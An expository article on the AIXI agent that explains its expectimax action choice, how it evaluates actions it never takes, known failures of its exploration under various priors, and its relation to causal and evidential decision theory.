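# How AIXI evaluates actions it will never take, and whether it treats its own choices as free

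## How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Its name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), his symbol for the agent's beliefs. AIXI starts with no knowledge of its world. It considers every computable way the world might work, gives simpler possibilities more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward over the rest of its life. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe it as a useful theoretical model of powerful goal-driven systems. It also underlies a formal measure of intelligence, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes as the reward an agent can expect across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. AIXI has the highest possible score on that measure by definition.

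No computer can run AIXI, so researchers use it for proofs and thought experiments. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proved that AIXI is not even limit-computable, meaning that no program can print guesses at its actions that eventually settle on the right ones. This corrected Hutter (2012), who had called AIXI's actions limit-computable in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Leike also showed that agents whose expected reward is arbitrarily close to AIXI's are limit-computable.

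AIXI chooses the best action by comparing it with the others, so it has to predict what would follow from actions it does not take. It treats each action as an input from outside the world it models. Researchers disagree about whether an agent should regard its own choices this way, and much of the disagreement depends on details of the definition.

### Actions, percepts and environments

At each time step $t$, AIXI takes an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. Leike gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor commands and data packets, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and a human supervisor or a built-in checking module supplies the reward. Rewards can be sparse. For example, a chess-playing agent might receive 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step.

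The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each action, after any history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept, given the history and the current action. Both rules may depend on the whole history, because AIXI is defined without assuming that the latest observation contains all the relevant information or that any situation repeats.

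The agent also needs a horizon, the point up to which it counts rewards. Hutter's simplest version has a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. Leike mostly gives the agent an infinite lifetime and shrinks later rewards by a discount factor so that their sum stays finite. The fixed lifetime is easier to follow, and using it omits nothing that matters here.

Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the agent and environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape, which the environment reads, and the environment writes percepts on another, which the agent reads. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot access. In each cycle, the agent writes an action, the environment reads it and writes a percept, and the agent reads the percept before the next cycle begins. A percept can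 therefore depend on every action up to that point, but not on later ones.

AIXI models an environment as a program that turns a tape of actions into a tape of percepts. The program does not include the source of the actions, so the same actions would produce the same percepts, or the same probabilities of percepts, whether they came from AIXI, a person or a coin toss.

A double bar records this arrangement in symbols. The expression

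$$\nu(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t})$$

stands for the probability that environment $\nu$ writes the percepts $e_1, \dots, e_t$ when its input tape carries the actions $a_1, \dots, a_t$.

### The mixture

AIXI does not know which environment it faces. In place of the true one it uses the mixture, a weighted sum over all the candidates:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t}).$$

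The weight $w(\nu)$ is larger for simpler environments. An equivalent construction runs every program on the actions and adds up $2^{-\ell(q)}$ for each program $q$ that outputs the percepts in question. Here $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves its weight. This weight is also the chance of producing the program by tossing a fair coin once for each bit. Program lengths depend on which universal machine runs the programs, and Leike shows that an unlucky choice of machine can make AIXI behave very badly.

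Learning needs no further machinery. A program that writes a percept different from the one that actually arrived drops out of the sum. Environments with chance in them lose weight gradually, in proportion to how poorly they predicted what happened:

$$w(\nu \mid \text{history}) = w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(e_{<t} \parallel a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t} \parallel a_{<t})}.$$

Here $e_{<t}$ and $a_{<t}$ are the percepts and actions before step $t$. The actions appear only to the right of the double bar. Each action determines which of an environment's predictions is tested, and the percept that follows shows how good that prediction was. Choosing an action does not by itself change the weight of any environment.

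The mixture gives no probability to actions. An ordinary conditional probability, $P(e \mid a)$, is the ratio $P(e, a)/P(a)$, so it requires a probability $P(a)$ that the action occurs. The double bar notation doesn't require one. Leike warns in a footnote that an environment is "*not* a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts". For example, with two possible actions, an environment has one complete distribution over percepts for each action, so the numbers it assigns to all one-step histories add up to 2, and after ten steps they add up to 1,024. (The mixture's totals are a little lower, since some programs stop writing.) Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, make the general point that the mixture, viewed as a function of whole histories, breaks the rules for a probability distribution exactly at the positions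 of the actions. To get a probability for a complete history, one has to multiply by the probabilities that a policy gives to the actions.

Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI's outlook to that of someone playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, and does not suppose that the game is also simulating the player.

### The expectimax formula

Hutter writes the whole of AIXI in one line. At step $k$, with the history up to then fixed, the agent outputs

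$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \,[\,r_k + \cdots + r_m\,] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum takes one possible sequence of actions and percepts, from step 1 to step $m$, and adds up the weights of all the programs that would output those percepts when given those actions. $U$ is the universal machine that runs the programs. This sum is the mixture from earlier, written in terms of programs. Since the past is fixed, programs that contradict it contribute nothing.

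The square bracket is the reward still to come in that life. Each $\sum_{e}$ averages over the percepts that might follow an action, and each $\max_{a}$ picks the action with the highest average at that point. The leftmost operator is $\arg\max$, which returns the best action itself rather than its value. To be true averages, the sums would have to be divided by the probability of the percepts received so far, but this probability is the same for every action available now, so omitting it doesn't change their ranking.

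The maxima and sums alternate because the agent will see $e_k$ before it has to choose $a_{k+1}$. Computer scientists call this expectimax. The calculation runs over a tree that branches at every action and every percept, working from the tips back to the root. AIXI takes a maximum over its future actions rather than assigning them probabilities, so it assumes that at each later step it will take the action it then judges best. With a fixed lifetime that assumption is sound, because the agent will rank the options at the later step as it did when planning.

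Values make the formula more compact. The value of a policy, $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$, is the total future reward that the mixture leads one to expect if the agent follows policy $\pi$ after history $h$. The value of an action, $Q^{*}_{\xi}(h,a)$, is the total to expect if the agent takes $a$ now and chooses as well as possible afterwards:

$$Q^{*}_{\xi}(h,a) = \sum_{e} \xi(e \mid h a)\,\bigl[\,r + V^{*}_{\xi}(h a e)\,\bigr], \qquad V^{*}_{\xi}(h) = \max_{a} Q^{*}_{\xi}(h,a).$$

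The single bar in $\xi(e \mid ha)$ marks the probability of the next percept alone. This probability is one double-bar expression divided by another, and it still involves no probability of $a$. Using this notation, Kim and Lee define AIXI as the policy that always takes the action with the highest $Q^{*}_{\xi}$.

### Ten pulls on two levers

Suppose the agent has ten steps and two levers, and may switch levers at any time. It considers only two possible worlds, A with weight 0.4 and B with weight 0.6, instead of the infinite class of programs. Lever L gives a reward of 0.5 per pull in both worlds. Lever R gives 1 per pull in world A and nothing in world B.

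For a single pull, L is the better choice, since R pays 0.4 on average. Over ten pulls the order reverses. If the agent tries R first and the world is A, it sees a reward of 1, discards B, and goes on pulling R for a total of 10. If the world is B, it sees 0, discards A, and collects 0.5 on each of the nine remaining steps, 4.5 in all. The value of trying R first is therefore

$$0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 4.5 = 6.7,$$

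against 5 for pulling L throughout.

| Way of acting | Total in world A | Total in world B | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| L throughout | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| R throughout | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| R first, then whichever lever proves better | 10 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| L first, then R, then whichever proves better | 9.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

At the first step, expectimax compares 6.7 with 6.5, not with the 5 in the last row, because the value of an action assumes the best possible play afterwards, and the agent could still test R after a wasted pull on L. The 5 is the value of the policy that never tests R.

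AIXI can expect more than 5 only because it reacts to what the first pull reveals. If it had to choose all ten pulls in advance, each R would be worth 0.4 and each L 0.5, so the most it could expect would be 5. An agent told at the start which world it was in could expect 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. AIXI expects 0.3 less than that because it has to find out by experiment, which loses it 0.5 in world B, and world B has a weight of 0.6.

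AIXI has no separate drive to explore. *From AGI to ASI* explains that exploratory actions score well when the information they provide is likely to raise later reward, and that novelty itself earns nothing. In this example, the choice depends on how many steps remain. On the last step, R would be worth 0.4 and L 0.5, so an agent that had not yet tested R would choose L. With two steps left, testing R is worth 1.1, compared with 1 for choosing L. However, AIXI does not always explore enough.

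### Three meanings of "an action it will never take"

In the lever example, AIXI will not pull L at the first step, but it still calculates a value of 6.5 for doing so. It evaluates this rejected branch of the expectimax tree exactly as it evaluates the branch it chooses, by putting the action on the input tape of every program and averaging the results. AIXI needs this value because it chooses an action by comparing the values of its options. Leike calls such rejected actions counterfactual, and observes that the agent receives no evidence about what would have happened if it had taken them.

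After R has given a reward of 1, one can also ask what reward L would have given at that same step. Running the surviving world on a tape with L in place of R gives the answer, 0.5. AIXI's rule has no term for regret and never uses this answer, because the formula fixes the actions before step $k$ and maximizes only over those from $k$ onwards.

In the remaining case, the history contains an action that the agent's policy would not have chosen. Suppose it records that the agent pulled L at the first step, although the policy prescribes R. Perhaps something interfered with the output, or perhaps a theorist is asking what the policy would do after such a history. This history is off-policy, whereas an on-policy history contains only actions the policy would choose. The expectimax formula still applies. With L taken as given, nine steps left and the weights still at 0.4 and 0.6, the formula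 gives R, now worth 6.0. When Hutter compares policies, he replaces a policy's past outputs with the recorded actions if the two differ, and leaves its present and future outputs unchanged.

Whether an optimal policy must follow the expectimax formula off-policy depends on the definition of optimal. Wyeth and Hutter define an optimal policy as one with the highest expected reward from the start, and they note that such a policy may ignore the formula off-policy. In the lever example, a policy that pulls R first earns 6.7 no matter what it would have done after pulling L. Leike's definition is stricter and requires the best attainable value after every history, including those the policy never reaches. The two definitions differ only in what they require of the agent after something disturbs it.

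### Causal and evidential decision theory

Two older philosophical theories, causal and evidential decision theory, recur throughout the debate about AIXI. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) state both theories for a single decision in which a state $s$, hidden from the agent, may influence both the agent's action $a$ and the percept $e$ that follows.

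An agent that follows causal decision theory judges an action by what the action would bring about. While it does so, it holds fixed its beliefs about everything the action does not cause, so its credence in the hidden state stays at $P(s)$:

$$P(e \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_{s} P(e \mid s, a)\,P(s).$$

An agent that follows evidential decision theory judges an action by what it should expect on learning that it has taken it. The action then counts as evidence about the hidden state, whether or not it has any influence there, and the credence becomes $P(s \mid a)$:

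$$P(e \mid a) = \sum_{s} P(e \mid s, a)\,P(s \mid a).$$

The best-known case in which the two give different answers is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, the evidential calculation gives an expected $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. The causal calculation favours taking both, because the contents are already fixed and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way. With these sums, the evidential calculation favours one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent. Everitt and colleagues argue that, because the predictor need not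 be very accurate, such problems are fairly common, for instance when employers try to predict whether a recruit will be trustworthy.

Everitt and colleagues add a second case, in which evidential decision theory seems to give the foolish advice. A parasite makes its hosts ill and also fond of cats, and the agent must decide whether to pet a kitten. Petting it is pleasant and cannot cause an infection, so causal decision theory recommends it. Evidential decision theory recommends against it, because people who pet kittens are more likely to carry the parasite. Philosophers have not settled the matter. In a 2009 survey that the paper cites, with 931 responses, 31.4 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 21.3 per cent favoured taking one.

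An older rule, which they attribute to the statistician Leonard Savage, avoids the dispute by assuming a function $P_a$ that takes an action as its input and returns the probabilities of the percepts. The rule picks the action with the highest expected utility under that function. To apply it to Newcomb's problem or the kitten example, somebody must first decide whether $P_a$ means $P(\cdot \mid \mathrm{do}(a))$ or $P(\cdot \mid a)$. AIXI's mixture already has the form of $P_a$, and because it contains no probability for the action itself, choosing an action cannot shift its weights in the way that evidential reasoning requires.

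## What AIXI can learn about actions it does not take

AIXI uses Bayes' rule to update its weights from the percepts it receives. Choosing an action does not change the weights, and AIXI receives percepts only for the actions it takes. What it can learn from them about other actions depends on how the environments in the mixture connect the percepts that follow one action with those that would follow another.

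### How experience changes the weights

Bayes' rule multiplies each environment's prior weight by the probability that the environment gave to the percepts received, then rescales the results. The policy's probabilities of choosing the actions depend only on the history, so they multiply every environment's term by the same factor and cancel. The same actions and percepts therefore produce the same weights whether AIXI, a tutor or a coin flip chose the actions.

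Write $h_k$ for the history before step $k$. Dividing the weight of one environment, $\nu$, by the weight of another, $\rho$, removes the rescaling as well:

$$\frac{w(\nu \mid h_t)}{w(\rho \mid h_t)} = \frac{w(\nu)}{w(\rho)} \prod_{k<t} \frac{\nu(e_k \mid h_k a_k)}{\rho(e_k \mid h_k a_k)}.$$

Each fraction in the product concerns a percept that followed an action the agent took. If $\nu$ and $\rho$ give the same probabilities all along the path, every fraction equals 1 and the ratio of their weights never changes, however much they differ off the path. Both weights can still rise as other environments are ruled out. For example, they might rise from 0.02 and 0.01 to 0.6 and 0.3, but the ratio would still be 2 to 1.

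### A lever with a trap

In the lever example, L always gives a reward of 0.5, while R gives 1 in world A, which has weight 0.4, and nothing in world B. With ten pulls, the agent tests R on the first pull, because it loses only 0.5 if the test fails.

Now add a trap. In world B, a single pull of R means zero reward for ever, whatever the agent does next. Pulling R first is now worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, against 5 for pulling L throughout. Waiting does not make the test attractive either. Pulling L $k$ times and then switching to R is worth

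$$0.5k + 0.4(10-k) = 4 + 0.1k,$$

which grows with every delay and reaches its maximum when the agent never switches. A longer life makes no difference, since R is worth 0.4 for each remaining step and L is worth 0.5.

So the agent pulls L ten times and sees 0.5 ten times. Both worlds give 0.5 for L, so the weight of world A is still 0.4. If the world is A, the agent has collected a total reward of 5 when it could have had 10, and nothing it has observed is evidence against its policy.

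Given its weights, the agent has made no mistake. It would lose everything by testing R in world B, so it would test R only if world A had a weight above 0.5. Without that trap, it would test R if world A had any weight above 1/11.

### On-policy convergence

AIXI does come to predict the consequences of its own behaviour correctly. Hutter proved a version of this in 2005, and Leike later strengthened it. The result concerns an agent with an infinite lifetime whose values are discounted and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $\mu$ be the true environment. If $\mu$ has a positive weight in the mixture, and policy $\pi$ acting in $\mu$ generates the history, then

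$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_t) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t) \to 0$$

with probability 1. In words, the reward that the mixture predicts for following $\pi$ approaches the reward that $\pi$ really earns. Hutter had shown only that the gap vanishes on average. The condition on $\mu$ is mild for AIXI, whose mixture includes every computable environment.

The proof relies on the mixture being a weighted sum that includes $\mu$. The mixture therefore gives every sequence of percepts at least $w(\mu)$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it. If the mixture's predictions kept differing substantially from those of $\mu$, its probability for the observed percepts would shrink relative to the true one until it violated this bound. So the two sets of predictions must converge, both for the next percept and for the whole future under $\pi$. Values are averages of rewards over that future, so they converge too.

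Both values in the theorem are for the same policy, which also generates the history. The value of a rejected action belongs to a different policy, one that takes the action, so the theorem does not cover it. For example, if the lever agent has an infinite lifetime, its estimate for L on the rescaled values is 0.5, which is correct in either world. Its estimate for R stays at 0.4, although the true value is 1 in world A and 0 in world B. Leike makes the general point that an agent may rate a better policy below its own and therefore never follow it or learn that it is better.

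AIXI rejects an action only when it estimates that action's value to be no higher than that of the action it chooses, and its estimate for the chosen action approaches the reward it actually receives. In the long run, then, AIXI cannot keep rating a rejected action above the reward it actually receives, because it would have tried that action. But it can underestimate an excellent action forever, and these are the errors that reduce its reward.

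### Orseau's proof

The lever agent avoids R because R might be disastrous. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau proved, in work from 2010 and 2013, that AIXI can miss better actions even when exploring carries no such danger. A policy is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the gap between its value and the best attainable value shrinks to zero. Orseau showed that no agent that maximises expected reward under a mixture of all computable environments is asymptotically optimal, whatever positive weights the mixture uses.

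In Leike's restatement, the proof begins with a simple environment with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 0.5. The other action explores, sending the agent down a corridor where it gets no reward. The corridor gets longer over time, so an agent that enters at step $t$ stays there until only a fraction $1/t$ of its discounted future remains. Its true value on entering is therefore at most $1/t$.

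Suppose AIXI kept entering the corridor forever. By on-policy convergence, its estimate of its own value at those moments would converge to zero along with the true value. But this environment is deterministic and has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight has never fallen below its initial value $w$. Since the agent could earn 0.5 per step in this environment by always taking the safe action, AIXI's estimate of the best it can do is at least $w \times 0.5$ and cannot converge to zero. So AIXI stops entering the corridor after some step $t_0$.

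A second environment is identical to the first up to $t_0$ and then changes so that exploring leads to the maximum reward. AIXI behaves exactly as it did in the first, because the safe action still gives a reward of 0.5 and AIXI never takes the action that would distinguish the two environments. From $t_0$ on, its value stays 0.5 below the best attainable. Orseau calls this the good enough effect, because the agent settles on a strategy whose rewards seem good enough that further exploration isn't worthwhile.

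### Priors that lock in a policy

Orseau's theorem holds for every prior but leaves open how badly AIXI might do. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that under some priors AIXI can do about as badly as any agent could.

They begin with any computable policy $\pi$, such as doing nothing, and an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$. From these they build an environment $\nu$ that generates percepts just as $\xi$ does while the agent follows $\pi$. At the first departure from $\pi$, the reward drops to 0 and stays there for ever, a condition they call hell. The new mixture is

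$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. It still gives every computable environment a positive weight, so it qualifies as a universal mixture.

While the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts of $\xi'$ make identical predictions, so their relative weights stay fixed at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for the hell environment and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for the ordinary mixture. Departing from $\pi$ earns nothing in the hell environment and at most 1 in the ordinary mixture, so its expected value is less than $\varepsilon$. The agent therefore continues with $\pi$ whenever it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the hell environment has about 99 per cent of the weight, and AIXI will stay with any policy from which it expects more than a hundredth of the maximum reward.

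Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior. In one of their examples, the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ predicts only every third bit correctly. AIXI then does worse than an agent that guesses at random. In the lever problem without a trap, a dogmatic prior could keep AIXI on L forever, because L always gives some reward. An agent that considers only the next reward avoids the problem in sequence prediction, because later punishment does not affect its choices.

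Their other construction, the indifference prior, applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps and, in the simplest case, two actions. It uses a universal machine that reads the first $m$ bits of each program, one per step, to determine whether to swap the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the rest of the program. All strings of $m$ bits have equal weight, and earlier percepts carry no information about the next bit, so whichever action the agent takes, the rest of the program is equally likely to receive either one. Every action therefore has the same expected value at every step, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

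Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the machines behind both priors are unnatural, but they could not find a criterion that excludes such machines. One candidate is to require that the chosen machine can imitate a standard one using only a short translation program. That program needs up to $m$ bits for the indifference prior, but seven bits are enough for the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The requirement also depends on which machine counts as standard, so the problem of choosing a machine remains.

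These results weaken the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible. AIXI scores highest on the formal measure of intelligence only if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. If the measure uses a different prior, an AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum.

### Death on and off the path

AIXI's ordinary mixture already contains something similar to the artificial hell environment. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities an environment assigns to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, after which it receives no percepts and takes no actions. They prove that, for an agent that maximises reward, dying has the same value as receiving a reward of 0 for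 ever, which is the worst possible outcome if rewards are never negative.

For any computable true environment, they show that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step goes to zero along the path it takes. This happens even when the risk is real, because only dying would be evidence of the risk, and the agent can't learn after it dies. Suppose the true environment kills the agent with probability 0.1 at every step, and a safe environment is otherwise identical. Each step the agent survives multiplies the weight of the true environment, relative to the safe one, by 0.9. After 20 steps, the ratio is about an eighth of its original value.

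AIXI may learn nothing about the effects of an action it never takes. In another example from Martin and colleagues, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff, which is certain to kill. AIXI never jumps. An environment in which the jump is fatal and one in which it is harmless give the same predictions for an agent that stays on the cliff, so their relative weights do not change from the prior. AIXI becomes certain that it will go on living, but may still give a high probability to dying if it jumped.

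In this case AIXI's belief about the rejected action is true, and AIXI does well to keep it. The lever agent in world A keeps a false belief for the same reason. Neither agent tests the action it rejects, so neither can learn from experience whether its belief is true.

### What still constrains the predictions

AIXI's predictions about rejected actions are not arbitrary, because once someone has chosen the prior, the mixture gives a definite probability to every percept after every possible action. Experience can also change these probabilities a great deal, since many environments that produce different percepts after rejected actions also produce different percepts after the actions AIXI takes.

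A small change to the levers makes this visible. Keep the trap, but let L pay 0.6 in world A and 0.5 in world B. One pull of L now identifies the world. In world A the agent then switches to R and collects 0.6 + 9 = 9.6, and in world B it stays with L and collects 5. Pulling L first is worth

$$0.4 \times 9.6 + 0.6 \times 5 = 6.84,$$

compared with 4 for pulling R first. After a first reward of 0.6, the agent's estimate for R rises from 0.4 per pull to 1, although it has never touched R.

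Shared structure of this kind is common in simple programs. For example, a robot may have often pushed cups off a table with its left arm and seen them fall. A program that uses one law of falling for both arms is shorter than one with a separate law for each, so it has more weight. Data from the left arm that support the shared law also make the robot more confident about what would happen if it used its right arm.

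However, the mixture also contains a program that follows the same law with one exception: if the right arm ever pushes a cup, the reward is 0 for ever. If the exception takes 20 extra bits to write, this program starts with about a millionth of the weight of the plain one. Every cup that the left arm pushes supports both programs equally, so the odds remain about a million to one however many cups it pushes. The robot disregards the exception only because of its preference for simplicity. There are countless other exceptions, some of them favourable. Whether their combined weight matters depends on the universal machine, and under a dogmatic prior it matters very much.

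AIXI can make good predictions about actions it does not take, provided that its prior correctly relates them to the actions it does take. On-policy convergence does not require this condition.

### Forced exploration

Leike notes that a Bayesian agent can learn enough to act optimally if a sufficiently exploratory policy generated its history. The problem is therefore how AIXI chooses actions, rather than how it updates its weights, and several researchers have proposed agents that choose differently.

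Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents ignore reward. The version for stochastic environments chooses the actions it expects to reduce its uncertainty about the environment the most. It learns to predict correctly even what would follow from actions it does not take. Tor Lattimore combined this agent with AIXI to make BayesExp, which explores when the information it could gain by exploring exceeds a threshold that slowly falls to zero. Otherwise it takes one step as AIXI would.

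In Thompson sampling, the agent instead draws one environment at random, with probabilities given by its current weights, and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. Then it draws again.

Both agents explore for long stretches at a time. Occasional random actions would not be enough, because the reward for exploring may come only after many exploratory actions in a row. Each stretch has to cover the agent's effective horizon, the period that carries nearly all the weight the agent gives to future rewards. If each reward counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, the next 459 steps carry 99 per cent of that weight.

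Exploration on this scale fixes the failure that Orseau found. Lattimore proved that the gap between BayesExp's value and the best attainable value goes to zero when averaged over time, provided the effective horizon does not grow too quickly. Leike proved that the expected gap for Thompson sampling goes to zero in every environment of the class. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2017) adapted BayesExp into a limit-computable agent with the same kind of guarantee.

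Exploring can do these agents permanent harm when they face the lever with a trap and have no fixed lifetime. Pulling R would reveal which world is the true one, a gain of about 0.97 bits of information. Pulling L reveals nothing, so that gain stays the same until BayesExp's threshold falls below it and BayesExp pulls R. Thompson sampling pulls R when it draws world A, which has probability 0.4 on each draw, so the chance that it has not pulled R after ten draws is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6 per cent. After pulling R, both agents earn twice what AIXI earns if the true world is A, but nothing forever if it is B.

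They still count as asymptotically optimal in world B, because the definition compares the agent's value with the best value achievable from its present position, which is 0 once the trap closes. Leike and Hutter object to this, and add that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

Regret is a stricter standard, which compares the agent's total reward with that of the best policy in hindsight. An agent meets it if its regret per step goes to zero. Leike shows that asymptotically optimal agents do so in environments that allow recovery from any mistake, given some minor conditions on discounting. With the trap, no agent can meet the standard in both worlds. To do well in world A, an agent must at some point pull R. Until it does, world B looks the same, so the same agent would pull R there too and lose 0.5 at every later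 step. An agent that never pulls R avoids this loss but loses 0.5 per step in world A. Which risk to take depends on how likely each world is, and before the first pull of R the agent can judge this only from its prior.

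## The view that an action is a free input, and why it makes AIXI reason causally

AIXI updates its weights only on percepts, not on its own choice of action. Hutter arrived at this design by combining two older theories. *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2005) describes sequential decision theory as suited to active agents in known environments, and universal induction as suited to passive prediction in unknown ones. AIXI uses universal induction to predict percepts and sequential decision theory to choose actions, so its model assigns probabilities to percepts but not to actions.

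### Choosing without predicting the choice

Hutter's lecture slides, which share the title *Universal Artificial Intelligence* with the book, give a small example. Carrying an umbrella has a loss of 0.1 in sunshine and 0.3 in rain. Wearing sunglasses has a loss of 0 in sunshine and 1 in rain. If the probability of rain is $p$, the expected loss is $0.1 + 0.2p$ for the umbrella and $p$ for the sunglasses, so the umbrella is better when $p$ is above 0.125.

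The calculation needs a forecast of the weather and a measure of how bad each outcome would be, but not the probability that the person will take the umbrella. A friend might want that probability to decide whether to bring a second umbrella. The person choosing has no use for it, because it could matter to them only by changing $p$, and the choice has no effect on the weather.

AIXI's actions usually do affect what happens next, so it needs a separate forecast for each action. This makes the calculation longer, but it is still the same kind of calculation. AIXI makes each forecast by supposing that it takes the action, and how likely it is to take that action is still irrelevant.

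Leaving the agent out of its own model also prevents a kind of contradiction. If a model predicted that the agent would turn left, the agent could consult the prediction and turn right, making the prediction false. A model that does not predict the agent's choices cannot fail in this way. Hutter calls AIXI sound because its construction keeps it free of internal contradictions, and he argues that it could learn any learnable task, probably better than any other unbiased agent.

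AIXI can ignore its own choices as evidence without losing information, provided nothing else in the world depends on how it chooses. Given a rule for breaking ties, its action is a fixed function of the history, and the weights already take account of every percept in that history. Someone who knew both the history and the function could work out the action beforehand, so they would learn nothing about the world from seeing AIXI take it. But if something else in the world does depend on the function, for instance because somebody has studied how the agent chooses, an agent that has not yet worked out its own choice could learn about that thing by discovering what it will do.

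### The player and the game

Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances, because AIXI treats its policy as fixed and assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite it. A comparison with a video game makes this look reasonable. A player who comes to a pit asks what the game will do if they press the jump button and what it will do if they don't. To answer, the player needs to know something about the game, but doesn't need a theory of why people press buttons. The game's code doesn't contain such a theory either, although it responds to every possible sequence of presses. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, notes that AIXI likewise plans its decisions instead of predicting them.

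Everitt and colleagues separate two assumptions in this kind of dualism: that the agent can affect the environment only by acting, and that nothing in the environment carries any further information about the agent. Both hold for a program that plays chess, Go or a video game, which they suggest is why researchers so often adopt the model. Wyeth adds that a video game will never operate on its player's brain. The assumptions may not hold for a robot, because its surroundings contain the computer that chooses its actions. Everitt and colleagues give two cases where this matters. If several agents run the same source code, their decisions are logically connected, so each agent can learn something about the others from its own decision. And an agent that has to check and repair itself, such as a distant space probe, needs an accurate model of its own workings.

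In conversation with Wyeth, Hutter has replied to such worries by saying that dualism has not been much of a problem for people. For much of history, many people believed that an immaterial soul made their decisions, and they mostly got along fine. They kept away from fires and cliffs, and they planned their harvests. If they were wrong about where their choices came from, it did little harm, because what they needed to know was what would happen if they took one action or another.

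In his slides, Hutter applies similar reasoning to robots. He expects that a robot rewarded for a task such as looking after a child will also maintain itself to earn that reward. He recommends training a robot in a safe environment first if it will work far from any human.

The comparison with people is weaker than it seems, because pain and inborn fears protected people's bodies whatever they believed about their souls. Designers could give AIXI something like pain by attaching a low reward to damage, but they would have to think of it. People who believed in souls also knew that wine or a fever could change a person's decisions. No environment that AIXI considers can change its policy, which is why critics have suggested that it might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens.

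### What Hutter has written about free will

Hutter has written about free will, but not as a basis for treating AIXI's actions as free inputs. He discusses what he calls the free will paradox in the last chapter of his 2005 book, and in his slides he asks how a mind governed strictly by physical laws can have free will. He answers by revising the ordinary notion, saying that he has "effective free will" if it is impossible to predict and tell his next decision. Elsewhere in the slides, he lists free will among the standard objections to machine intelligence that critics also raise against AIXI, and refers readers to Shane Legg's 2008 thesis for replies.

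Hutter's definition concerns what others can predict about an agent, so a program whose next output nobody could predict would have effective free will whether or not it modelled its own choices. The definition leaves open whether an agent should assign a probability to its own next action, and Hutter does not connect it with AIXI's action tape when he presents it.

### The hidden state and the do-operator

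To find out how much AIXI's treatment of actions has in common with causal decision theory, one needs a model in which an action could be evidence. Everitt and colleagues build one from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. A hidden state $s$ has an arrow to the action $a$ and another to the percept $e$, and the action has an arrow to the percept. The probability of all three together is a product with one factor for each:

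$$P(s, a, e) = P(e \mid s, a)\,P(a \mid s)\,P(s).$$

The middle factor describes how the hidden state influences the agent's choice.

The do-operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, represents an intervention from outside. To intervene on the action, one sets $a$ to the chosen value and deletes the factor $P(a \mid s)$, because the hidden state no longer has any part in determining the action. Conditioning on the action keeps that factor and divides by the overall probability of the action. The results are

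$$P(s, e \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(s)\,P(e \mid s, a), \qquad P(s, e \mid a) = P(s)\,\frac{P(a \mid s)}{P(a)}\,P(e \mid s, a).$$

Summing the first expression over $s$ gives the rule of causal decision theory, and summing the second gives the evidential rule. The two expressions differ only by the factor $P(a \mid s)/P(a)$, which is above 1 for hidden states that make the action more likely than usual and below 1 for those that make it less likely.

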